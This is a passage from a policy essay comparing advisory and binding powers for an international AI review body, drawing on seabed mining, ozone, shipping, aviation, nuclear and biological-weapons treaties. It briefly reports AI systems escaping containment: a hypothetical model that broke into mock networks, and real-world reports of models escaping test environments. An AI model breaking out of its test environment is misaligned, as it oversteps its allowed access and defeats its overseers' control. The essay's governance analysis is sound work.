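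The body should publish its recommendations and developers' replies unless they contain information that would help an attacker or a competitor. Developers could keep technical details private, as governments do in nuclear peer review, but they should not be able to hide that they rejected a recommendation. The body also needs the right to check developers' claims itself, because a review based mainly on reports did not overturn Japan's claim to have implemented the nuclear convention.

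Professional reviewers should examine every plan in full, whoever submitted it. If the body relies on comments from busy governments, a few conscientious members will probably do most of the reviewing and go easy on their allies, as in the Antarctic case. The body should keep each recommendation open until someone has confirmed the change, and publish a list of those still open.

These rules would still have little effect unless someone outside the body had agreed to act on its findings. That outside commitment is the main difference between the FATF and the other three precedents, and it is probably the hardest part to arrange for AI. Governments could begin with their own purchases, which need no treaty. A ministry could require bidders to have answered every recommendation about a system, and refuse to buy it while a serious security finding was unresolved.

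## What would binding decisions add, and what would they cost?

A ministry that refuses to buy a system has power over its developer only as a customer. Binding decisions would also reach developers that sell nothing to governments, because their home states would be legally required to carry out the decisions. But binding powers would be harder to negotiate than advisory ones, and a mistaken decision would do more damage than mistaken advice.

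### Four powers that people call binding

The word "binding" can refer to any of these powers:

- a duty to submit a development plan;
- a duty to wait until a standstill ends;
- approval as a condition, which means that a project may not start until the review body agrees;
- an order to stop a project that is already under way.

The differences between binding powers are clearest when the reviewers do nothing. If Quillon only has to submit its plan and wait 42 days, it can then start training even if the reviewers have not responded. If it needs their approval, it has to keep 200,000 chips idle until they respond, unless the treaty counts silence as consent. If the reviewers only have the power to order a stop, Quillon can train until they use it. Under American merger law, companies that must notify the government of a deal must also wait, at first usually for 30 days. They can then complete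 the deal unless the government persuades a court to block it.

The type of binding power also affects who has to produce the evidence. To order a stop, the body would normally have to show that a project is dangerous, but if projects needed its approval, the developer would have to show that its project is safe enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about who should carry this burden. Luca Righetti recommends tests that would persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on developers, as other high-risk industries do, though they accept that developers cannot yet prove they understand how their systems reach conclusions.

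A body that approves plans would still need the power to stop projects. Quillon's reviewers accepted its revised plan, and the system broke into six mock networks anyway. The company halted the run itself, but another developer might have carried on.

### What a legal duty adds without enforcement

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and that it owed compensation. The judgment was binding, but nobody could enforce it. The United States never paid, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

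A legal duty can still have effects in such cases. If a state has written the treaty into its own law, its courts may apply a decision that the current government dislikes. A state injured by a breach may also suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, for example by withholding promised trade privileges. It has no such right when another state merely rejects advice.

### Mining plans on the ocean floor

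Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) already decides whether mining projects may go ahead on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company sponsored by a member state submits a *plan of work*. The Legal and Technical Commission reviews it and makes a recommendation to the ISA's Council of 36 member states.

The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/48/263*, a 1994 agreement that changed the Convention's mining rules, gives the Commission's advice unusual weight. If the Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

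Three of the chambers have only four members each, representing large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. If everyone votes, 13 of the 36 members can prevent a plan from being rejected, and so can two members of one of these chambers. A critic quoted by Sustainable Investor called the Authority "almost constitutionally incapable of saying 'no'".

The rule protects a plan only after the Commission has recommended it. Without that recommendation, approval needs two thirds of the Council, and a majority in any chamber can block it. The Bangladesh Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that at one session the Council approved one exploration plan and only took note of the Commission's position on another. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to protect refusals instead. An expert finding against a project would then stand unless a special majority of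 states overturned it.

The Authority can also be slow. According to DSM Observer's *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited's plan of work for exploration* (2020), a Jamaican company applied on 4 June 2020, the Commission reviewed the application in July, and the Council approved it on 10 December. That took 189 days, during the pandemic, compared with 47 in the Quillon example. According to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but no company has yet asked it for permission to mine commercially. So nobody knows how the voting rule would work in a more important case.

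In 2021 Nauru announced that a company it sponsored would apply to mine the seabed, which gave the Council of the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining regulations. If the Council missed the deadline and an application was pending, it had to "consider and provisionally approve" the plan without them. The *Co-Facilitators’ Second Briefing Note* (2023) records that governments could not agree on whether the Council might postpone this decision. Some argued that approval without regulations would breach the duty to protect the marine environment. Others answered that the text did not allow a delay, though the Council could still reject a plan that broke the existing rules. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the regulations are still unfinished. An AI body could easily face the same problem if it had a deadline to judge a new kind of system before anyone had agreed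 on the tests, so its treaty should specify what happens in that case.

The more serious problem for the Authority is that the United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to speed up seabed mining under a 1980 American law. Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven companies had since applied to the United States for rights in international waters. One of them, an American subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, wants many of the areas for which the firm's other subsidiaries already have contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the firm was keeping to those contracts, and in June 2026 the firm's subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal.

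According to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), the company still expected in early November that the United States would decide on its permit by mid-December. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that a state outside the Convention still has duties under customary law to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects beforehand. That argument may help in court, but it would not give the Authority a vote on an American permit. An AI developer could similarly turn to a government outside the treaty, and the most powerful country that might stay outside, the United States, is already home to most of the leading developers.

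### When would a penalty be needed?

A simple model helps show when advice is enough. Suppose the review body has told two states, A and B, to hold back their riskiest projects. The numbers measure how well each state does, with A's result first.

| | B follows the advice | B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A follows the advice | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A ignores it | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B follows the advice, A gets 7 by ignoring it and 6 by following it. If B ignores the advice, A gets 3 by ignoring it and 1 by following it. B is in the same position, so both ignore the advice and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get by following it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Better information does not solve it, because even a state that is certain the other will follow the advice gains by ignoring it.

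Now suppose the decision is binding and a state that ignores it loses *p* points. Ignoring it alone yields 7 − *p*, which is less than the 6 from joint compliance if *p* is above 1. Joint compliance is then stable, because neither state gains by abandoning it alone. But it can still fail if the states distrust each other. With a penalty of 1.5, a state that expects the other to ignore the decision would get 1.5 by doing the same and only 1 by complying. With a penalty above 2, ignoring the decision yields less than 1 even in that case, so complying is best whatever the other state does.

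A state's decision to comply depends on the penalty it expects. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to deter cheating as well as a guaranteed penalty above 2. States that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish each other without a court. A state that cheats gains one point once, but it may lose three points in every later round if the other state stops complying. This threat works poorly for AI if a single round of cheating could give a state a permanent lead.

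A state that ignores the advice while the other complies might gain less, say 5 instead of 7. For example, a reckless project could harm its host state first, or the state's lead might disappear within months. A state that is sure the other will comply would then comply too, even without a penalty, because 6 is better than 5. But if it expects the other to ignore the advice, it would still do the same, because 3 is better than 1, so both could keep ignoring the advice.

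Credible information can solve this problem. If *q* is the probability that the other state follows the advice, following it yields 6*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and ignoring it yields 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Following is better when *q* is above two thirds. Reviewers who could show each state that the other had stopped might raise *q* above that level without any power to punish.

While the states distrust each other, they ignore the advice in both cases, so it is difficult to tell which case applies. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that careful developers should not stop while others continue, which is consistent with a reward of either 7 or 5. The most useful evidence would be what a state or company does when it has good reason to believe that its rivals have stopped. If it stops too, information may be enough. Researchers could also measure how long a lead of a few months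 lasts, and see whether governments in negotiations mostly ask for proof of compliance or for exemptions.

The historical cases are all ambiguous. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its own programme. That looks like the prisoner's dilemma, except that some Soviet officials apparently believed the Americans were cheating too. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks this autumn, which no law required, suggests that racing ahead is sometimes worth less to a company than one might expect, but we can infer little from it about two governments that think AI could decide the military balance between them.

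### Proposals to start with binding powers

Some researchers want binding powers from the start. Scholefield and colleagues propose a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, under which training that uses more than a set amount of computing power could continue only under close supervision. National institutes would examine a model during development, at intervals they approved, and would have access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause the project.

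The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions leave enforcement to states. A pause would therefore be an order based on expert findings, and it would work only if governments obeyed the experts. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too, and Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

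The standard of proof is a weak point. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet the paper quotes the British institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Strict institutes might therefore stop nearly everything, while lenient ones might accept weak evidence.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The draft sets these limits, which its writers describe as guesses:

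| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report beforehand, including all training code; approval required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless an executive council grants an exception |

Quillon's run would be 300 times over the limit. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, would have been about 20 times over it. An international agency would therefore review plans only for systems far smaller than today's frontier models. If the agency did not respond to a report within 30 days, the reported run could go ahead, but the agency could extend this period as often as it liked. It could also order a pause in a single run or a class of runs.

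The draft backs these powers with severe penalties. The council could require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member state could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of chips.

In the model's terms, the draft treaty sets the penalty for cheating so high that it would outweigh any advantage. That works only if states believe the threat. A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons may not be credible, and carrying it out could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

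A better argument for acting early is that enforcement may become harder. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that governments can monitor a ban now because advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, and large data centres are visible from space. As algorithms and chips improve, smaller and less visible projects could become dangerous. A body that spent ten years gaining trust as an adviser might then have fewer ways to enforce its decisions. Miotti also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite similar doubts about nonproliferation. But nuclear agreements left several powers with their weapons, whereas he wants every country to forgo superintelligence.

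The Baruch Plan is the best-known attempt to establish strong international control of a technology before it had spread. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a UN commission in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to weapons, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

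Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments did not found the IAEA until 1957, and it has never had powers like those Baruch proposed.

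The order of steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and end its own programme while the United States still had bombs, which in the model is close to accepting 1 while the other side gets 7. Stalin had also made the bomb an urgent priority in 1945, so perhaps no version of the plan would have persuaded him. A proposal that let the current leaders in AI keep their most capable systems while others stopped would probably meet the same objection.

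An international body can start with strong powers, even though one attempt to negotiate them failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention had binding bans and inspections when it entered into force in 1997, and it now has 193 parties. But many of them had no chemical weapons to give up, and none has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. Binding limits on frontier AI would probably be harder to agree on, because governments and companies want it far more than most armies wanted nerve gas.

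### Fewer members or weaker duties

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, argues that precise, legally binding duties make states' promises more credible, especially if an outside body interprets them. But states bargain harder over such duties and give up more control of their own affairs. Softer commitments are easier to agree on and leave states room to learn when nobody is sure what a rule will do.

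Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that the more a treaty requires states to change, the more they usually gain by cheating, so a demanding treaty needs stronger enforcement. The penalties that would make a binding AI body effective could therefore also deter important states from joining.

If the members of an advisory body host 90 per cent of the world's dangerous projects, and its advice makes a tenth of those safe, the body has made 9 per cent of all dangerous projects safe. If binding powers reduced the members' share to 30 per cent, the body would have to make 30 per cent of their dangerous projects safe to achieve the same result, and a larger share if developers moved to countries outside the treaty.

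Supporters of binding powers can reply that the number of members matters much less than who they are. If the United States and China both joined, a body with ten members could cover most frontier projects, while a body with 150 members but without those two could cover very few. States could also make some duties binding and leave others advisory. A government would give up far less control by accepting a duty to submit a plan and wait than by accepting a foreign veto over its leading company.

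### Mistaken refusals and delayed benefits

Even fairly accurate reviewers would often refuse safe plans if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose reviewers assess 20 plans a year, one of which is dangerous, and refuse 80 per cent of dangerous plans and 10 per cent of safe ones. On average they would refuse 0.8 dangerous plans and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70 per cent of their refusals would be mistakes.

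That may still be worthwhile. If each mistaken refusal cost $1 billion, roughly the cost of leaving Quillon's chips idle for 100 days, binding review would pay for itself as long as a dangerous project would have done more than about $2.4 billion of damage. A serious cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could easily do more. But nobody knows the reviewers' real error rates, and this calculation leaves out the benefits people would have gotten from the delayed AI system.

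Drug regulation has produced both kinds of mistake. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In the following decades, American patients waited years longer than Europeans for some useful heart drugs. The victims of a bad approval are easy to identify, but the people an earlier approval would have saved usually are not. For the same reason, AI reviewers who can refuse a project will probably be too cautious.

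A treaty can limit the damage from refusals and delays. Refusals could expire after 60 days unless the reviewers renewed them with new reasons, and the body could approve the early part of a run while it questioned the rest. The treaty could also require the body to estimate what the public would lose from a delay. Automatic approval after a deadline would force reviewers to act, as it does at the Seabed Authority, but a developer could then gain by submitting a plan too complicated to assess in time. Limited extensions would solve that problem.

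### Who would control the controllers?

Companies have reason to try to influence a body that can block projects. Most people who can assess a frontier training run have worked for a frontier developer, or may want to later. Established companies could also support safety requirements that they can afford and new competitors can't. Both could lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control over the people who are supposed to supervise it. An advisory body can be captured too, but those disadvantaged by its advice can ignore it.

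Governments might also vote to hold back a rival's leading company, or to protect their own. The annotated draft treaty would let the agency's director-general change limits on computing power immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. A director-general who misused the position could cause great harm before the executive council reacted. Reviewers would also receive the training code of every project they examined, which would make the agency extremely attractive to spies.

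The treaty could provide legal safeguards by listing the only grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and allowing appeals to independent judges. The body should have no right to develop AI itself, so that it could not stop a competitor for its own benefit.

A few companies and the governments that host them already have most of this power, and critics of a powerful international body should also compare it with that arrangement. The Trump administration kept the British institute from testing new American models for several weeks, without having to justify itself to any international court. An international body could make that power more accountable, or it could become another powerful institution that is hard to control. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the body's judges were independent and had access to the evidence.

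### What the European Union has done with its powers

The closest existing example of binding powers covers only the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers do not need the Commission's approval to train a model.

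So far, the European Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself.

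On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said formal investigations were possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

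Four months is too short to judge the system, and any regulator would need information before it imposed a fine. The law's scope may be a more lasting problem. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission could act against a badly contained test only after containment failed. A review body would need a treaty that expressly covered training, testing and internal use.

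The fines might not be enough to make a developer stop. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, about what Quillon would lose by leaving its chips idle for five months. A company that expected a longer halt might prefer to pay. Exclusion from the European market could cost it much more, and the Commission can impose that even if the company's own government has joined no treaty.

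## By what legal steps can a treaty body gain power over time?

The European Union gave the Commission its powers over AI models in a single law, which a majority of member governments could have passed against the wishes of a few. No legislature has that authority over states in general, so an international body gains a power only when states consent to it. A state may consent to a specific duty or to a procedure that will produce duties later, and some procedures count silence as consent. Before joining, a government will want to know who will make the later decisions, whom those decisions will bind, whether its parliament will vote again and how it could still refuse a new duty.

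### A general treaty first, limits later

A *framework convention* is a general treaty that sets up institutions and leaves specific duties to separate treaties called *protocols*. In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each state had to ratify the protocol separately, so a state that disliked the limits could stay in the convention without accepting them.

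The negotiators also agreed on a quicker way to tighten the limits later. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an *adjustment* takes four steps:

1. Experts assess the existing limits at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
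4. Six months after the UN has notified the parties, the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

No state has to ratify an adjustment. A party that cannot accept one can only leave the protocol, which requires a year's notice and is not possible in the first four years. The parties agreed on the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991.

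Adjustments made the Montreal Protocol stricter. In 1987, the richer parties promised to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After two rounds of adjustments, they had to cut it by 75 per cent from 1994 and end it by 1996, except for uses the parties considered essential.

But an adjustment can only change the rules for chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add a chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They agreed in October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, but the US Senate did not consent until September 2022.

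An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The parties could lower the trigger for review from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations by adjustment, since every state that ratified the treaty would have expected such changes. Letting the body refuse projects would need a protocol, because that would be a new kind of power. The parties to the ozone treaty have so far made their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large state would react if the others outvoted it. Consensus was easier for them because chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs in sight by 1990, while a developer that has to give up a training run has no obvious substitute.

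### Silence as consent

Governments adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The requirement also becomes harder to meet as more countries join a treaty. If a treaty needed 25 ratifications to take effect and now has 150 parties, an amendment would need 100 acceptances.

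The 1974 version introduced *tacit acceptance*, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure. All parties may attend the meeting of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee that considers an amendment, and two thirds of those voting can adopt it if at least a third of the parties are present. Governments then normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected. A government that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year.

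An amendment therefore takes effect at least 18 months after adoption, and IMO says that most take 18 to 24 months. Governments do not need to ratify each amendment. A government that objects does not have to apply the new rule, but other governments then no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Those ships could face extra inspections in foreign ports, which probably discourages objections.

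Tacit acceptance covers only the technical rules. An amendment to the main articles of SOLAS, or to its chapter of general provisions, needs express acceptance by two thirds of the parties and binds only those that accept it. Changes to IMO's founding treaty are even slower. In November 1991 IMO's members agreed to add an existing committee to that treaty, and the change took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*.

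For an AI body, tacit acceptance would suit details that go out of date, such as the required contents of a development plan and the methods for testing a checkpoint. But a small ministry might miss the deadline to object and be bound by a rule its staff had not read. A blocking rule based on computing power instead of tonnage would also probably let the United States block any amendment alone.

### Audits that became compulsory

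The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) moved from voluntary to compulsory audits in about three years. Its members had worried since 1992 that some governments were not supervising their airlines properly. In 1996 it began donor-funded assessments of states that agreed to them. Within two years it had carried out 67, which confirmed a worldwide problem, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. The heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits in November 1997. ICAO's Assembly approved them in October 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999.

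The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gained the power to audit its members' aviation authorities without amending its founding treaty. Its Assembly passed a resolution, and its Council approved a standard memorandum for every member to sign without changes. A state could have refused, but that would have shown every other government that it did not want outsiders to examine its aviation authority. The United States had also been assessing foreign authorities itself since 1992 and restricting airlines from countries that failed. Many governments probably preferred an audit by an organisation they belonged to.

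ICAO also widened access to the results in stages. During the voluntary phase, it gave them only to the state concerned. From 1999 it sent a summary to all members, and it later shared full reports with them and put summaries on its public website. ICAO says it had examined 187 of its 193 members by January 2025.

The aviation journalist Graham Warwick wrote in 1998 that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. These powers are limited. A state has to accept the audit and answer questions, but ICAO cannot ground an airline. If ICAO finds an immediate danger, it tells the other members, which can then ban flights themselves.

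IMO moved more slowly and formally than ICAO. Its Assembly approved voluntary audits in 2003, which began in 2006. In 2009 the Assembly decided to make them compulsory from January 2015, according to MBSHC's *IMO Audit Scheme* (2013), a paper for a conference of hydrographic offices. This required amending several treaties, mostly by tacit acceptance, and the duty took effect on 1 January 2016, a year late. PortNews' *100 audits completed under IMO Member State Audit Scheme* (2023) reported that IMO had audited 100 of its 175 members by March 2023. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* says that IMO releases a state's reports only as that state authorises, and publishes general lessons without naming states. IMO's audits therefore have a firmer basis in treaty law than ICAO's, but they put less public pressure on governments.

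In both cases the voluntary phase trained auditors and let governments see how the procedure worked. ICAO's voluntary audits also produced strong evidence, since the states with the most to hide were presumably the least likely to volunteer. An AI body could gather similar evidence by reviewing the regulators of willing states. It could also review the plans of willing developers, but governments would have to pass national laws before it could require developers to take part.

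### One inspection agreement after another

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acquired its inspection powers through separate agreements with consenting states. Its Board of Governors approved the first agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, in January 1959 over strong opposition. The Soviet Union called these inspections, known as *safeguards*, a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries (Fischer 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*). The Board adopted its first general safeguards system in 1961. Under this system, inspectors had to give a week's notice before a routine visit, and the host government chose their airport and route and could have officials accompany them everywhere. After the Soviet Union changed its position in 1963, the Board extended the system to large reactors in 1964 and revised it in 1965.

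Those agreements covered particular plants or deliveries of fuel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. West Germany and Japan feared industrial espionage and resented that their American, British and French competitors had no such duty. The Board made concessions to them in the system it approved in 1971, under which inspectors would normally visit only agreed points in plants that the government had declared.

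Iraq exploited that gap. It had ratified the treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections, but in 1991 inspectors discovered a large weapons programme it had hidden. The Board responded by confirming, between 1991 and 1993, that the agency already had the right to look for undeclared material, because the existing agreements covered "all" material in peaceful use. The negotiators of the 1971 system had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state reported. In February 1993 the Board used this right to demand access to two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the UN Security Council.

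Other measures needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to conclude one. By December 1999 the Board had approved 46 protocols. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

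A state that accepts these powers can later stop cooperating. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for some years without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. Iran cannot suspend its older safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). But in February 2026, after attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran told the agency that carrying out safeguards normally had become "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026).

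Mayhew (2023) argues that most of this growth followed some unwelcome discovery, and it took decades. The most useful detail for an AI treaty is the word "all". If the treaty lets the body check all training runs above the threshold, and not only submitted plans, the body may later look for hidden runs without a new agreement. Otherwise, states would have to negotiate again after the first scandal. The IAEA's record with the most powerful states is less encouraging. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards only on facilities they offer, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier AI developers.

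### A body that works before its treaty takes effect

The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built an organisation without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. They set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature (CTBTO, 2025). The Commission has since built about 300 stations and laboratories that can detect the shock, sound or radioactive traces of an explosion. These facilities detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

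This route is fast because the signatories can make the decisions without waiting for ratification. They pay for the commission and receive its data. A state can refuse by not signing or by not allowing stations on its territory. The commission's powers are correspondingly small. It cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious explosion, because the signatories agreed to allow such visits only after the treaty enters into force.

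The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only if 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors, ratify it. The negotiators wanted to bind every state that might build a bomb, but this rule also gave each of the 44 a veto. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify only about 10 per cent of the time. The real chance was lower. India had said before the vote to adopt the treaty that it would not sign, and in October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

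Indonesia was the last of the 44 named states to ratify the treaty, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Russia then withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reported that the treaty had 178 ratifications by September 2025, but ratifications from nine of the 44 were still missing. Supporters hold a conference every two years or so to encourage these states to ratify, but the conference has no power to change the rule.

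Other treaties have set conditions for entry into force that are less likely to block them. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, from states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America has strict conditions, but each state could waive them for itself, and most did. An AI treaty could combine the two by requiring ratification from states with a minimum share of the world's frontier computing power, while letting willing states start earlier among themselves. If the United States stayed out, those states would review very few projects, but they would have a working institution that it could join later.

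Governments could also agree to apply parts of the treaty provisionally, which the law of treaties allows. The duty to submit plans would be a good candidate in countries whose constitutions permit provisional application.

### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it created no inspectors or organisation. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

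In 1991 the parties asked government experts whether verification was possible. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that some of them, used together, could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would visit some of them and investigate suspected attacks or secret programmes.

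On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol and that no redrafting would change this. His government argued that a weapons programme could fit in a small building and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, so visiting inspectors would miss it. It also argued that the visits could expose the secrets of American drug companies and of the country's defences against germ weapons. Supporters answered that the visits would at least make cheating riskier, and that without the protocol there would be no inspections at all.

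The negotiators worked by consensus, and few governments wanted to continue without the United States. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their conference for a year. The protocol might have failed anyway because of other unresolved disputes. Iran and several other developing countries, for example, wanted looser controls on exports of biological technology in return for accepting it. In 2006 the parties agreed to hire three staff to support the convention, and in 2022 they set up a working group to discuss verification, among other subjects.

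This case is the most like AI of those covered here. In both, the dangerous activity looks like ordinary commercial research, a hidden project may be hard to find, and the companies with the most to lose from visits are in the United States. An AI body would have one advantage, because a frontier training run needs a very large data centre, which is harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

### Why some bodies stay at their first stage

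Some treaty bodies have failed to gain power largely because opponents could block the next step. One state's refusal was enough in the biological weapons talks, and any of 44 states can keep the test-ban treaty from taking effect. Other bodies have rules that let them proceed even when some members are reluctant. ICAO's Assembly could decide by majority, and a SOLAS amendment fails only if the objectors are numerous or own much of the world's fleet.

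Evidence from the first stage also helped, because ICAO could show governments the results of 67 assessments. The Biological Weapons Convention had no organisation to collect such evidence and relied on voluntary reports from its parties, many of which never sent any. Shocking discoveries did not make up for this. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret germ weapons programme, and Iraq admitted to one in 1995, yet the talks still failed in 2001. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme had more effect, perhaps because an agency and a board that could act on it already existed.

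A successful first stage can also weaken the case for a second. Governments already receive the test-ban commission's data, so ratification would give them less than it would have in 1996. If developers followed most of an AI body's recommendations, their governments would probably see less need to give it binding powers.

The five routes here are well known because they produced results, so they can't be used to estimate how often treaty bodies gain power. Many treaty organisations have changed little since they were founded, and fewer people write about them.

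### Writing later powers into the first treaty

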